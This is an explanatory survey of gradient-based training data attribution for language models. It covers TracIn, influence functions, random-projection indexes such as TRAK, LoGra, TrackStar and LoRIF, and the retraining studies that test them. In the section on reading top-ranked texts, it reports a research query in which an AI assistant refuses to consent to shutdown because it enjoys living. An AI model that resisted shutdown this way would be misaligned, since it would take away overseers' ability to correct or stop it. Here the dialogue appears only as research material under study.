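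Random projection shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers with d rows, where d is much smaller than the number of parameters. If the random numbers are suitably scaled, the dot product of two shortened gradients equals the original dot product on average. At d = 8,192, a 14 GB gradient shrinks to 16 KB, and the dot product of two unrelated gradients of length 1 has a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.011. The program can store the shortened gradients and reuse them for later queries.

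### The first experiments

The main test of TracIn in 2020 was finding wrong labels. Pruthi and colleagues changed the labels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, each to the wrong class that a trained model scored highest. They trained a network on the altered data and ranked the images by self-influence, the TracIn score of an example with itself as the query. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. Influence functions and another method, representer points, found fewer than half in the first 20% of their rankings.

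Inverting the Hessian of the whole network would have taken too much computation, so the comparison used only the last layer for both influence functions and TracIn. A second comparison, on a smaller network for handwritten digits, used all the layers. TracIn did better again, but the solver for the influence function sometimes failed to converge and gave noisy scores.

A more basic limitation is that this test uses each example as its own query. The dot product is then the squared length of the example's gradient, so the ranking shows only which examples have large gradients. Mislabelled images have large gradients, and finding them is useful, but this gives little evidence of whether TracIn can find the causes of some other output. Hammoudeh and Lowd likewise question how far contrived tests with wrong labels carry over to real uses.

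Pruthi and colleagues also applied TracIn to a text classifier trained on 560,000 summaries of Wikipedia articles. One query was an article from the office-holder class about Manuel Azaña, a president of Spain. The training examples that most raised the loss on it included three articles from the artist class. Two were about a Polish poet and an American pop singer who were also politicians, and the third was about an Irish musician whose father was a politician. These articles look like plausible sources of confusion, but the researchers did not retrain the classifier without them.

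### Examples with very large gradients

To get those readable results, Pruthi and colleagues had to filter out the training examples that the model misclassified. Such examples have large gradients and appear as strong influences on many different queries.

The dot product of two gradients is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the query's gradient has length 1. A garbled document with a gradient of length 100 and a cosine of 0.05 scores 5, while a relevant document with a gradient of length 2 and a cosine of 0.9 scores 1.8. Gradient lengths can vary by several orders of magnitude across a training set, according to Hammoudeh and Lowd, so an unusual example with a long gradient can rank near the top for almost every query.

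The opposite problem affects examples that the model has learned well. For the correct next token, the gradient with respect to the model's score for that token has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to it. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the gradient's size falls from 0.5 to 0.01. A text that taught the model a fact can therefore look unimportant by the end of training.

Earlier checkpoints can help with this. In the digit experiment, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with full tracing than scores from the last one. On CIFAR-10, the checkpoint after 30 passes through the data picked out more mislabelled deer and frogs than the one after 150, which picked out more mislabelled trucks. Using too few checkpoints can miss the period when the model learned something. Pruthi and colleagues recommend choosing checkpoints where the loss is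 falling steadily and sampling more often where it falls fast.

The usual remedy for large gradients is to divide each gradient by its length, which turns the dot product into a cosine. Hammoudeh and Lowd do this at every checkpoint and call the result gradient aggregated similarity (GAS). In the example above, the relevant document then scores 0.9 and the other scores 0.05. RelatIF, an earlier correction for influence functions, divides by the length of H⁻¹∇ℓ(z) instead, so it has to solve for that vector for every training example. A cosine may give a more sensible ranking, but it no longer estimates a change in loss, because a larger gradient does move the parameters further.

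Isonuma and Titov compared these variants on a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it on eight datasets, then trained it again without each dataset in turn, for the same number of steps. They measured how the loss changed on toxic statements (ToxiGen), sentences about gender and occupations (WinoBias) and false answers to questions (TruthfulQA). The table gives the correlation between these changes and each method's scores, first for training datasets of equal size, then for unequal ones. TracIn used a checkpoint every 10,000 steps.

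| Method | ToxiGen | WinoBias | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen, unequal | WinoBias, unequal | TruthfulQA, unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint, dot product | −0.12 | 0.42 | 0.16 | −0.25 | 0.45 | −0.52 |
| Last checkpoint, cosine | −0.05 | 0.52 | 0.45 | −0.34 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| TracIn | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.59 | −0.19 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Influence function (Arnoldi solver) | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.25 | −0.34 | 0.58 | −0.36 |

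The cosine beat the dot product in five of the six columns, and in four columns using several checkpoints beat using only the last. No method was reliable, including the influence function. Each correlation is a rough estimate because there were only eight datasets. Isonuma and Titov were also promoting their own method, which makes the model unlearn each dataset and which did better on most of these tests. Even so, the results give little reason to trust TracIn's ranking of whole datasets without checking it.

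### The wrong optimiser

TracIn's formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train nearly all modern language models with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. At each step, it updates the parameter using the first average divided by the square root of the second, and also shrinks the parameter slightly.

The division changes how much each parameter contributes. Suppose one parameter's training and query gradients are typically about 1, and another's are about 0.001. In TracIn's dot product, the second parameter contributes a millionth as much as the first. But AdamW moves both parameters by similar amounts, so the second one's real contribution is about a thousandth of the first's. TracIn therefore understates the second parameter's relative contribution by a factor of about a thousand.

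Momentum, the running average of gradients, spreads an example's contribution to the weight updates over many steps. With the common setting of 0.9, a tenth of the contribution is applied in the step that used the example, and it takes seven steps to apply half of it.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this mismatch matters. They repeated training runs with the same starting values and batches, but left one example out of one update, and recorded the change in the final loss. They compared these changes with a formula known as SGD-influence:

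effect ≈ η · ∇ℓ(q, final θ)ᵀ · (I − ηH)⋯(I − ηH) · ∇ℓ(z, θ at the step that used z)

Each later step has its own bracket, containing that step's learning rate and Hessian. The brackets do what the factor 1 − ηh did in the two-parameter example. TracIn leaves them out and uses the query's gradient at the time of the step instead of at the end of training. SGD-influence is therefore more complete, but like TracIn it assumes plain gradient descent. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW that also tracks how the example changes the optimizer's two running averages. The table gives the rank correlation between each formula's scores and the measured effects of the examples in models trained with AdamW.

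| Model and training data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

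Matching the optimiser roughly doubled the correlation on the language models. When Deng and colleagues trained the image models with plain gradient descent instead, SGD-influence did better (0.939 against 0.447 in one case). This is good evidence that the improvement came from the match rather than from some other advantage of the new formula.

Most of the remaining error comes from treating each step's response as linear. This error grows with the learning rate and accumulates over the steps between the example's use and the end of training. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, doubling the number of training texts, which lengthened the run from 48 steps to 96, cut the AdamW version's correlation from 0.672 to 0.327. At 10⁻⁵, the same change cut it only from 0.810 to 0.785.

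These runs were very short, and the best correlations came from models that had hardly changed. The small network's correlation reached 0.948 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but AdamW moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so 78 steps would shift it by less than 0.0001. The study is therefore weak evidence about full pretraining. It also did not measure how well TracIn's own scores correlate with the effects of retraining.

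The AdamW version needs about three times the memory and computation of SGD-influence. Even for Llama 3.2-1B, Deng and colleagues could track only small random subsets of the parameters, and they averaged the scores over ten subsets. They also derived a way to estimate each example's error without retraining. On the image models, these estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true errors.

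For choosing training data, the paper recommends predicting an example's effect only a few steps ahead. On the digits, predicting 5 steps ahead worked best at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 steps at 10⁻³ and 25 steps at 10⁻⁴. The paper also tests TracIn for selecting fine-tuning data for Llama 3.2-1B. In all eight comparisons, models trained on TracIn's selection predicted the test text less well than models trained on data chosen by SGD-influence or the AdamW version. The comparisons did not include randomly chosen data, so they do not show whether TracIn's selection was better than chance.

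### SOURCE and MAGIC

Unrolling means calculating how an example's effect carries through every later training step, as SGD-influence does. Exact unrolling requires the parameters from every step and repeated multiplication by Hessians. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that including the Hessians makes one unrolling method, HyDRA, about 1,000 times slower. HyDRA's faster version leaves them out, which makes it almost the same as TracIn.

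*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a compromise called SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments. Within each segment, SOURCE treats the curvature and the gradients as stationary and independent of each other, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains. One formula then gives the effect of all the steps in a segment, using curvature estimated with EK-FAC. In the two-parameter example, where the curvature is constant, a single segment gives almost exactly the surviving effects in the table.

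SOURCE does not assume that training has converged, and it can separate stages such as pretraining and fine-tuning. An influence function computed on the combined data treats the final parameters as the best ones for both stages, which may be false if the model has forgotten some of what it learned in the first. In experiments with six checkpoints, Bae and colleagues found that SOURCE predicted the results of retraining without groups of examples better than existing methods did. It still requires training gradients at several checkpoints, as TracIn does, and it also requires curvature estimates.

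*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids these approximations by calculating the exact derivative of one output of the final model with respect to the weight of every training example. It does this by working backwards through the whole training run. The starting parameters and the order of the data are fixed, so the same dataset always produces the same model. The result therefore describes one particular model rather than an average over random seeds.

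They tested it by removing random sets of 1% of the training data and retraining. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than chance. Part of this gap may come from the test, which used a single training run, while the existing methods are designed to predict an average over random seeds.

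To achieve this accuracy, MAGIC needs a separate pass back through the entire training run for each query, because each derivative starts from one output. Each pass takes at least about as much computation as training did. TracIn, by contrast, can compute a training gradient once and compare it with hundreds of queries. MAGIC also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data weights. Many standard procedures don't, but developers can often modify them to meet this requirement.

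Even an exact derivative gives only a straight-line prediction, so it would badly underestimate the effect of deleting all thousand copies of answer A.

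## How are gradient methods made cheap enough for a whole training corpus?

Influence functions and TracIn both need a gradient for every training example, and those gradients are too large to keep. The usual remedy is to compute each gradient once, compress it to a few thousand numbers and save the result in an index. A new query then needs only its own gradient and a search through the index. The procedure has four steps:

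1. Compute each training example's gradient on the finished model, and shorten it to d numbers by random projection with a fixed matrix P.
2. Save the short gradient to disk.
3. Estimate the curvature from the short gradients, as a d by d matrix R. Its entries are averages of products of pairs of gradient entries, as in the Gauss-Newton Hessian.
4. Shorten the query's gradient with the same P, multiply it by the inverse of R, and take its dot product with every short gradient in the index.

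The score is the influence function's formula with short vectors in place of long ones:

score(z, q) = (P∇ℓ(q))ᵀ R⁻¹ (P∇ℓ(z))

With d = 65,536 and two bytes per number, a short gradient takes up 131 KB, and a million of them take up 131 GB, which fits on one ordinary drive. The uncompressed gradients in the earlier 7-billion-parameter example take up 14 petabytes, about 107,000 times as much.

### Why random projection preserves dot products

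Suppose the entries of P are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d. One row p turns two gradients x and y into the numbers p·x and p·y. Their product is the sum of pᵢpⱼxᵢyⱼ over all i and j. The terms with i ≠ j average zero because pᵢ and pⱼ are independent, and the terms with i = j average xᵢyᵢ/d. Each row therefore contributes (x·y)/d on average, so the sum over d rows averages x·y.

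For two unrelated gradients of length 1, the random error around this average has a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.0039 at d = 65,536. The error doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so a larger model doesn't need a longer index entry for the same precision.

A larger corpus needs more precision. Among 365 million unrelated passages, the largest random error would be nearly six standard deviations, or about 0.023. A passage whose true cosine with the query is 0.01 could easily rank below passages that match only by chance.

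### TRAK and LESS

Park and colleagues introduced TRAK, the best-known early version of this procedure, in 2023. TRAK differentiates the log-odds of the right answer, log(p/(1 − p)), rather than the loss. In logistic regression, the log-odds are exactly linear in the parameters. TRAK then multiplies the score by 1 − p to convert it back into an effect on the loss.

TRAK suits a classifier, which gives one answer per example, better than a language model, which predicts hundreds of tokens. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested TRAK on fact retrieval. They measured the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first sentence that states the fact, so a method that always puts such a sentence first scores 1. TRAK scored 0.401 when choosing among about 300 candidate sentences per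 fact, but 0.001 on all 19.6 million sentences. Part of the problem was that TRAK applies the factor 1 − p once per example, using an average over the tokens. A variant that applied it to each token separately scored 0.122.

TRAK also multiplies the whole gradient by P, and this compression can take more work than computing the gradient. For a model with 8 billion parameters and d = 4,096, the multiplication takes 8,192 operations per parameter, while computing the gradient of a 512-token text takes about 3,072 per parameter.

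LESS, which Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024 for choosing instruction data, avoids much of this by taking gradients only for LoRA's low-rank corrections, which contain far fewer values than the full weight matrices. It also adjusts the gradients using the Adam optimiser's running averages and compares them by cosine similarity. LESS works only for fine-tuning, where it has since become a baseline for tracing behaviour learned from preference pairs.

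### LoGra: projection inside each layer

Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) introduced LoGra in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* to project the gradients of all the weights with less computation. A layer's gradient is a sum over tokens of products of two vectors, the activations entering the layer and the gradients backpropagated to its output. LoGra shortens each vector separately, then multiplies them.

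For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, one 64 by 4,096 random matrix shortens the activations to 64 numbers, and another does the same for the backward values. Their products, summed over the tokens, form a 64 by 64 matrix with 4,096 entries. The two random matrices contain about 524,000 numbers in total, whereas a single matrix that shortened the full gradient to 4,096 numbers would contain 69 billion. For a whole model with 8 billion parameters, Choe and colleagues put the size of the random matrices at 1 GB with LoGra and 128 TB with projection of the full gradient. LoGra also never forms the full gradient. Chang and colleagues note that Pruthi and colleagues had already described the same two-sided projection in their TracIn paper.

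LoGra attaches a small side branch to each layer. The branch multiplies the layer's input by a random matrix that shortens it, then by a 64 by 64 matrix of zeros, then by a random matrix that lengthens the result. Because of the zeros, the branch doesn't change the model's output, but the gradient of the 64 by 64 matrix is exactly the short gradient for the index.

However, some random errors become larger. Suppose two tokens have identical activations but unrelated backward values, so their gradients have a true dot product of zero. If both gradients have length 1, the error in the estimated dot product has a standard deviation of about 0.13, compared with 0.016 for a one-sided projection to 4,096 numbers. Summing over many tokens and layers should reduce this error.

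Choe and colleagues ran LoGra on Llama 3 8B with a billion tokens of web text. One A100 processed 4,696 tokens a second while building the index, so the whole corpus takes about 59 hours. The index filled 3.5 TB, which would cost about $75 a month at the storage price they quote. Disk space, not computing power, limited them to a billion tokens.

Once the index was built, LoGra scored 79,004 pairs of queries and training examples a second, about 6,500 times as many as EK-FAC. By the LoGra paper's estimate, EK-FAC would need 11,300 GPU hours to score 256 queries against the corpus. At the measured speed, LoGra would need less than two, plus the 59 hours for the index. But the version of EK-FAC in this comparison handled only four queries at a time and recomputed the training gradients for each batch. Grosse and colleagues' query batching shares one pass among hundreds of queries, which would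 make the gap much smaller.

### TrackStar, step by step

Chang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, combined several of these ideas in TrackStar and presented it at the ICLR conference in 2025. For each text z, TrackStar computes

G(z) = R^(−1/2) · P · (∇ℓ(z) / √V)

and the score of a training example is the cosine between G(z) and G(q). The steps are as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every parameter except the token embeddings, summed over the tokens. For a query, count only the tokens of the answer, not those of the prompt.
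2. Divide each entry by √V, where V is the optimiser's running estimate of that parameter's average squared gradient.
3. Shorten the result with a two-sided projection. The 8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, which TrackStar pools into eight groups of four, keeping attention and MLP weights apart. Each of the 16 resulting matrices shrinks to 64 by 64, which makes 65,536 numbers in total.
4. Multiply by R^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the curvature matrix. Applying it to both the query and the training example has the same effect on their dot product as applying R⁻¹ once.
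5. Divide by the length of the vector.

**Optimiser correction.** Step 2 divides gradients by √V to prevent a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating the score. TrackStar can do this for each parameter separately because the division comes before the projection, which mixes the parameters. The division is better understood as a first correction for curvature than as a simulation of the optimiser, because an optimiser step divides only the training gradient by √V, while TrackStar also divides the query's gradient. Chang and colleagues note that the correction is equivalent to using the diagonal of a Gauss-Newton Hessian, though they also describe it as making the score more faithful to training.

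**Task-specific curvature.** Chang and colleagues used queries such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA". All queries of this type share a template, so their gradients share a large component that has nothing to do with Carleton College. Training texts that resemble the template then score highly for every query. To prevent this, TrackStar mixes two curvature matrices, one from the queries and one from the training data:

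R = λ·R_query + (1 − λ)·R_train

For example, suppose the average squared gradient along the template direction is 100 for queries and 1 for training texts, and along a direction specific to one fact it is 1 for both. With λ = 0.9, R is 90.1 along the first direction and 1 along the second, so the template counts about a ninetieth as much as it otherwise would. Using R_query alone would give too much weight to directions that are rare among the queries. With few queries, the matrix might also have no inverse.

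Chang and colleagues chose λ so that the mixture reduces the weight of roughly the top 1,000 of the 65,536 directions. The resulting λ was 0.90 for short Wikipedia sentences and 0.99 for web pages, whose gradients are larger. A new task needs a new R, but TrackStar can apply it to the stored gradients without recomputing them. If there is no common task, TrackStar can use R_train alone.

**Normalisation.** Step 5 reduces the scores of long or unusual texts with large gradients. To measure what each correction adds, Chang and colleagues searched the 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences with different versions of the method. They evaluated each version by MRR and by a tail-patch test, which measures how much the probability of the correct answer rises after one more training step on a retrieved text. The last column averages this rise over the top ten texts for each query.

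| Corrections used | MRR | Tail-patch rise |
|---|---|---|
| Projection only | 0.064 | 0.35% |
| Normalisation | 0.266 | 0.65% |
| Normalisation, R_train | 0.290 | 0.85% |
| Normalisation, optimiser | 0.300 | 0.71% |
| Normalisation, optimiser, R_train | 0.295 | 0.87% |
| Normalisation, optimiser, mixed R (TrackStar) | 0.365 | 0.90% |

Normalisation alone accounts for about two thirds of the gain in MRR. The optimiser correction adds almost nothing once R_train is present, probably because both correct for curvature. The mixed R mainly helps find sentences that state the fact, although BM25 was still better at that.

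Chang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model on two passes through 160 billion tokens of web text. They then indexed all 365 million passages so that TrackStar could score every passage for every query. Grosse and colleagues had relied on a keyword filter or scanned a small part of the corpus. Building the index took about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations, half as many as training the model, assuming six operations per parameter per token.

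The index filled 87 TB, or about 240 KB per passage, more than a hundred times the size of the text itself. Results for the smaller models, with 154 million and 1 billion parameters, had begun to level off at 65,536 dimensions. Results for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving, but there was not enough memory for a larger index.

### LoRIF: smaller entries, larger projections

Large indexes are also slow to read. Loading 87 TB from a drive at 7 GB a second takes about three and a half hours. On a small scale, *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) found that LoGra spent 96% of each search loading data from an index of GPT-2 gradients.

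LoRIF approximates LoGra's 64 by 64 gradient matrix by the outer product of two vectors, u and v, with 64 entries each. The index stores 128 numbers per gradient instead of 4,096, and the dot product of two approximated gradients is (u·u′)(v·v′).

LoRIF's approximation is crude, capturing only 30% to 39% of the squared size of the short gradients in GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. But the space it saves allows a larger projection, which mattered more. On GPT-2, LoRIF reached an LDS of 0.207 with 16.6 GiB of storage, while LoGra needed 143.7 GiB to reach 0.214.

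A larger projection makes the curvature matrix a problem again. One layer of GPT-2, projected to 147,000 numbers, would need a matrix of 87 GB. LoRIF keeps only the r directions in which the training gradients vary most, and treats the curvature in every other direction as equal to the damping constant λ. The score becomes

(1/λ) · [ q·z − Σ σᵢ²/(σᵢ² + λ) · qᵢzᵢ ], summed over the r directions

Here q and z are the short gradients, qᵢ and zᵢ are their components along direction i, and σᵢ² is the curvature in that direction. The first term is plain gradient similarity. The second removes most of the contribution of high-curvature directions. If λ = 1 and σᵢ² = 99, it removes 99% of direction i's contribution.

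Li and colleagues tested LoRIF on OLMo 3 with 2.2 million fine-tuning examples and on Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, with 3.8 million. The table lists the storage, the time to score 1,000 queries, and the tail-patch rise after one training step on all the top-ranked examples together.

| Model and method | Storage | Search time | Tail-patch rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, LoGra | 1,639 GiB | 782 s | 0.55% |
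| OLMo 3 7B, LoRIF, small index | 81 GiB | 36 s | 0.50% |
| OLMo 3 7B, LoRIF, large index | 647 GiB | 470 s | 0.99% |
| Apertus 70B, LoGra | 1,815 GiB | 1,088 s | 0.18% |
| Apertus 70B, LoRIF, small index | 334 GiB | 223 s | 0.26% |
| Apertus 70B, LoRIF, large index | 1,335 GiB | 844 s | 0.39% |

The test on a 70-billion-parameter model used a relatively small dataset. Li and colleagues cut each example to 512 tokens, so the whole set contains less than 2 billion tokens, about 1% of the corpus that TrackStar indexed. LoRIF also doesn't recover everything that compression loses. On GPT-2, the best LoRIF setting reached an LDS of 0.343, while EK-FAC reached 0.394 without compressing the gradients. However, EK-FAC took 20 hours to score 487 queries, and LoRIF took less than five minutes.

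### Changing the model instead of storing gradients

Another approach stores no training gradients. It moves the model's parameters a short distance along the query's gradient and measures how the loss on each training example changes. By the same approximation that TracIn uses, raising the query's loss in this way changes the loss on z by about

η · ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ ∇ℓ(q)

Running the model on z before and after the move gives the dot product of the two gradients without computing ∇ℓ(z).

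Isonuma and Titov used this idea to trace whole datasets. Their main method, UnTrac, needs a separate unlearning run for each training dataset. The reverse version, UnTrac-Inv, makes the model unlearn the test texts once and then measures the loss on every training dataset. The two give the same result to a first approximation if unlearning takes a single step on a single batch. UnTrac-Inv worked best with large batches and was fairly sensitive to the learning rate and the number of steps.

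*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to individual passages and to text that the model has written itself. Its method, DABGO, trains two copies of the model for ten steps each, one to make the query text more likely and the other to make it less likely. It then ranks the training passages by the absolute difference between their losses under the two copies.

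At each step, DABGO divides each parameter's gradient on the query by that parameter's average squared gradient over the training data, so parameters that matter a lot to the rest of the data move less. For small moves, the result is close to an influence function with a diagonal Hessian. Using two opposite moves also cancels the error from the loss's curvature along the way. But taking the absolute value hides whether a passage made the output more or less likely.

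Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on a small GPT-2-type model trained on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts. One training step on the three passages DABGO ranked highest changed the probability of the query text by 101% on average. The change was 83% when they used only the copy of the model trained away from the query, and 23% when they used only the copy trained towards it.

DABGO saves storage, but not much computation. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, so running DABGO's two copies of the model takes about four, compared with six for a gradient. Each query needs its own copies, so two queries take more computation than building a reusable index. DABGO also needs the average squared training gradients, although a sample of the data might be enough to estimate them. It is therefore most attractive for a single query on a corpus that nobody plans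 to search again.

### The remaining pass over the data

Even with compression, the developer still has to compute gradients over the whole corpus. For OLMo 3, Li and colleagues needed 68 hours on one H200 GPU to build LoGra's index and 72 hours to build the largest LoRIF index. Computing the gradients took nearly all of that time, so the size of the index hardly affected the total. Building an index for Apertus took between 180 and 200 hours on two GPUs. Choe and colleagues say that a gradient pass over a pretraining corpus often costs more than $1 million. Each index also applies to only one set of parameters, so after further training the developer has to rebuild it to attribute the new model's behaviour.

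A developer with only one batch of queries can score each training gradient as it is computed, without building an index. The open-source library Bergson (*Bergson*, 2026) supports both this and gradient indexes on disk. It includes the first open-source versions of TrackStar, SOURCE and MAGIC. According to its *Trackstar* documentation page, one command estimates the two curvature matrices, mixes them and scores the training set. The command saves the query gradients and the scores, but not the training gradients.

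The backward pass takes less compute if it covers less of the model. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compute gradients only for the last four blocks of layers, so the backward pass can stop there. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, also leaves out LoRIF's curvature correction. It processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks by testing how well gradient similarity predicted which maths questions a model would start answering correctly after training. Two blocks gave noticeably worse predictions, and six or eight gave hardly better ones. This test on maths questions is a narrow basis for ignoring the earlier layers when tracing other behaviours.

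Curvature can change how training examples are ranked, although the justification given for leaving it out is that only the ranking is needed. In Li and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, plain dot products of the projected gradients had an LDS, which measures only order, of 0.058, compared with 0.312 for LoGra at the same storage. Normalising the gradients may make up for part of this difference, as it did in the TrackStar experiments.

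## Do the examples that gradient methods rank highest really cause the behaviour?

Early evidence that gradient methods find real causes in large language models came mostly from researchers reading the top-ranked texts and judging them plausible. Several groups have since retrained models to check. Their results suggest that the rankings pick out data that affects the behaviour, but many individual texts may rank highly only because they resemble the query.

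### Reading the top-ranked texts

One of Grosse and colleagues' queries was a dialogue in which a user asks an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and the assistant refuses because it enjoys living and learning. For their 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 texts all shared short strings of words with this dialogue but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in America after the Revolution and contained the word "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top text came from a story in which a spaceship's computer pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. Both share the query's theme of wanting to go on living, though they have few words in common with it.

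Grosse and colleagues also found influence between texts in different languages. The scores roughly followed a power law, with a few very high scores and a long tail of lower ones. Because the influence was spread over many texts, they concluded that models don't usually produce an output by memorising a handful of them. However, a text's influence fell to almost nothing when its key phrases came in the opposite order to those in the query, which fits poorly with abstract generalisation.

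When a training text shares a theme with a model's answer, that is weak evidence that the text caused the answer, because a large corpus contains texts on almost every theme. If one text in 100,000 is about reluctance to die, a search of ten million texts covers about a hundred of them. A method that returns any ten of these will seem to explain the answer, whether or not those ten affected it. In the shutdown example, the assistant had also been fine-tuned, but the influence calculation covered only pretraining data, so it could not have identified any fine-tuning examples that taught the assistant to talk about itself in this way.

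In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They made the broader claim that models reason by drawing on procedural knowledge, learned from texts that show how to do a kind of task, rather than by retrieving texts that contain the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues report that, for factual questions, documents supporting the fact appeared in the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

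The word "drives" in that title implies causation, which a ranking alone can't establish. Two worked calculations share digits, equals signs and a step-by-step layout, so their gradients could be similar even if training on one did nothing to help the model solve the other. Sindlinger and colleagues make the related objection that neither this study nor the TrackStar experiments isolated the property that the influential texts supposedly supplied.

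### Similarity of hidden states

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), by Li, Zhao and colleagues, reached a more sceptical conclusion, finding that a much simpler score, the similarity of hidden states, identified the relevant training examples better than influence functions did.

A hidden state is the vector of activations at one layer for one token, often the last token of the text. The score is the cosine similarity between the query's hidden state and the training example's. Computing it requires one forward pass per text and no gradients.

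The dot product of two examples' gradients at a layer is (a·a′)(g·g′), the similarity between their activations (a) multiplied by the similarity between their backpropagated gradients (g). Hidden-state similarity uses only the first factor, so it ignores what the model would learn from the training example.

For instance, suppose the query is "The capital of France is Paris", and the model gives Paris and Lyon a probability of 0.5 each. One training text says the capital is Paris and another says it is Lyon. The activations just before the answer are identical in all three texts, so both training texts have a hidden-state similarity of 1 with the query. But the backward values at the model's output are (−0.5, 0.5) for the query and the Paris text, and (0.5, −0.5) for the Lyon text. The dot product with the query is therefore 0.5 for the Paris text and −0.5 for the Lyon text, which correctly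 indicates that the Paris text supports the answer and the Lyon text opposes it.

When hidden-state similarity outperforms influence functions, whether the result counts against influence functions therefore depends on the test. If the test counts an example as relevant because it belongs to the same category as the query, a method can pass by measuring resemblance alone. The result is still a problem for influence functions when the whole category did cause the behaviour, as with planted examples, because a good causal method should find those too.

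### Filtering out a property and training again

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more controlled test with the retrained models described earlier, which had 125 million or 356 million parameters and were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. They limited their queries to cases that the model trained on the full corpus got right and the model trained without sentences containing the relevant property, such as a grammatical construction, got wrong. These cases are the most likely to depend on the removed sentences. They then measured precision at ten, the share of the ten highest-ranked training sentences that belonged to the removed set.

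Each query was a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. A training example's score was its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. For example, a training sentence about boys or injuries affects both "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", so most of its influence cancels out.

The table gives the results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

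| Property | Correct and incorrect sentence | Accuracy before and after filtering | Precision, gradient similarity | Precision, TrackStar | Precision, K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1%, 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Words like "anymore" | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0%, 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
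| "Which" questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7%, 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0%, 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

For facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital, precision was at most 35% for a model trained on openly licensed text and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. These figures are low but far above chance, since the sentences removed for all the facts together made up 0.6% of the first corpus and 1.2% of the second.

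K-FAC was the most consistent method, coming first on all four grammatical properties and close behind TrackStar on facts. Gradient similarity was usually the weakest, although TrackStar did worse on "which" questions. Some of these comparisons used few queries, with only 33 for words like "anymore" and 69 for existential "there".

### Did the controlled study measure cause?

Sindlinger and colleagues retrained without the sentences that had the property, rather than without the sentences that a method ranked highest. Their study shows that the removed set mattered as a whole and that influence functions tend to find members of it, but not that the particular top-ranked sentences mattered.

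A sentence outside the removed set could still be a cause of the behaviour. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help teach a model that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. When Sindlinger and colleagues examined K-FAC's top ten, most of the sentences that lacked the target property contained related evidence like this. For words like "anymore", some had a negation but none of the target words. So the 30% precision for reflexives doesn't mean the other 70% of sentences were irrelevant.

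On the other hand, a sentence inside the set could rank highly only because it shares a word with the query. Of the reflexive sentences that K-FAC found for the largest model, 96% contained the same reflexive as the query. A keyword search scored 100% on reflexives because the filter had defined the set by the presence of those words, while K-FAC scored 30%. A method can therefore achieve high precision in this test by finding sentences that resemble the query.

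The rankings were generally better for queries the model had learned from the removed sentences, as they should be if they reflect learning. This is some of the best evidence in the study that influence functions track something causal. But for reflexives and "which" questions, K-FAC found similar sentences almost as often when the model had not learned from them.

The labels also contain errors. Sindlinger and colleagues checked a sample of sentences by hand. Only 62% of the sentences that the filter marked as "which" questions were "which" questions, and the filter marked only 62% of the real ones. This makes the 50.4% for that property hard to interpret.

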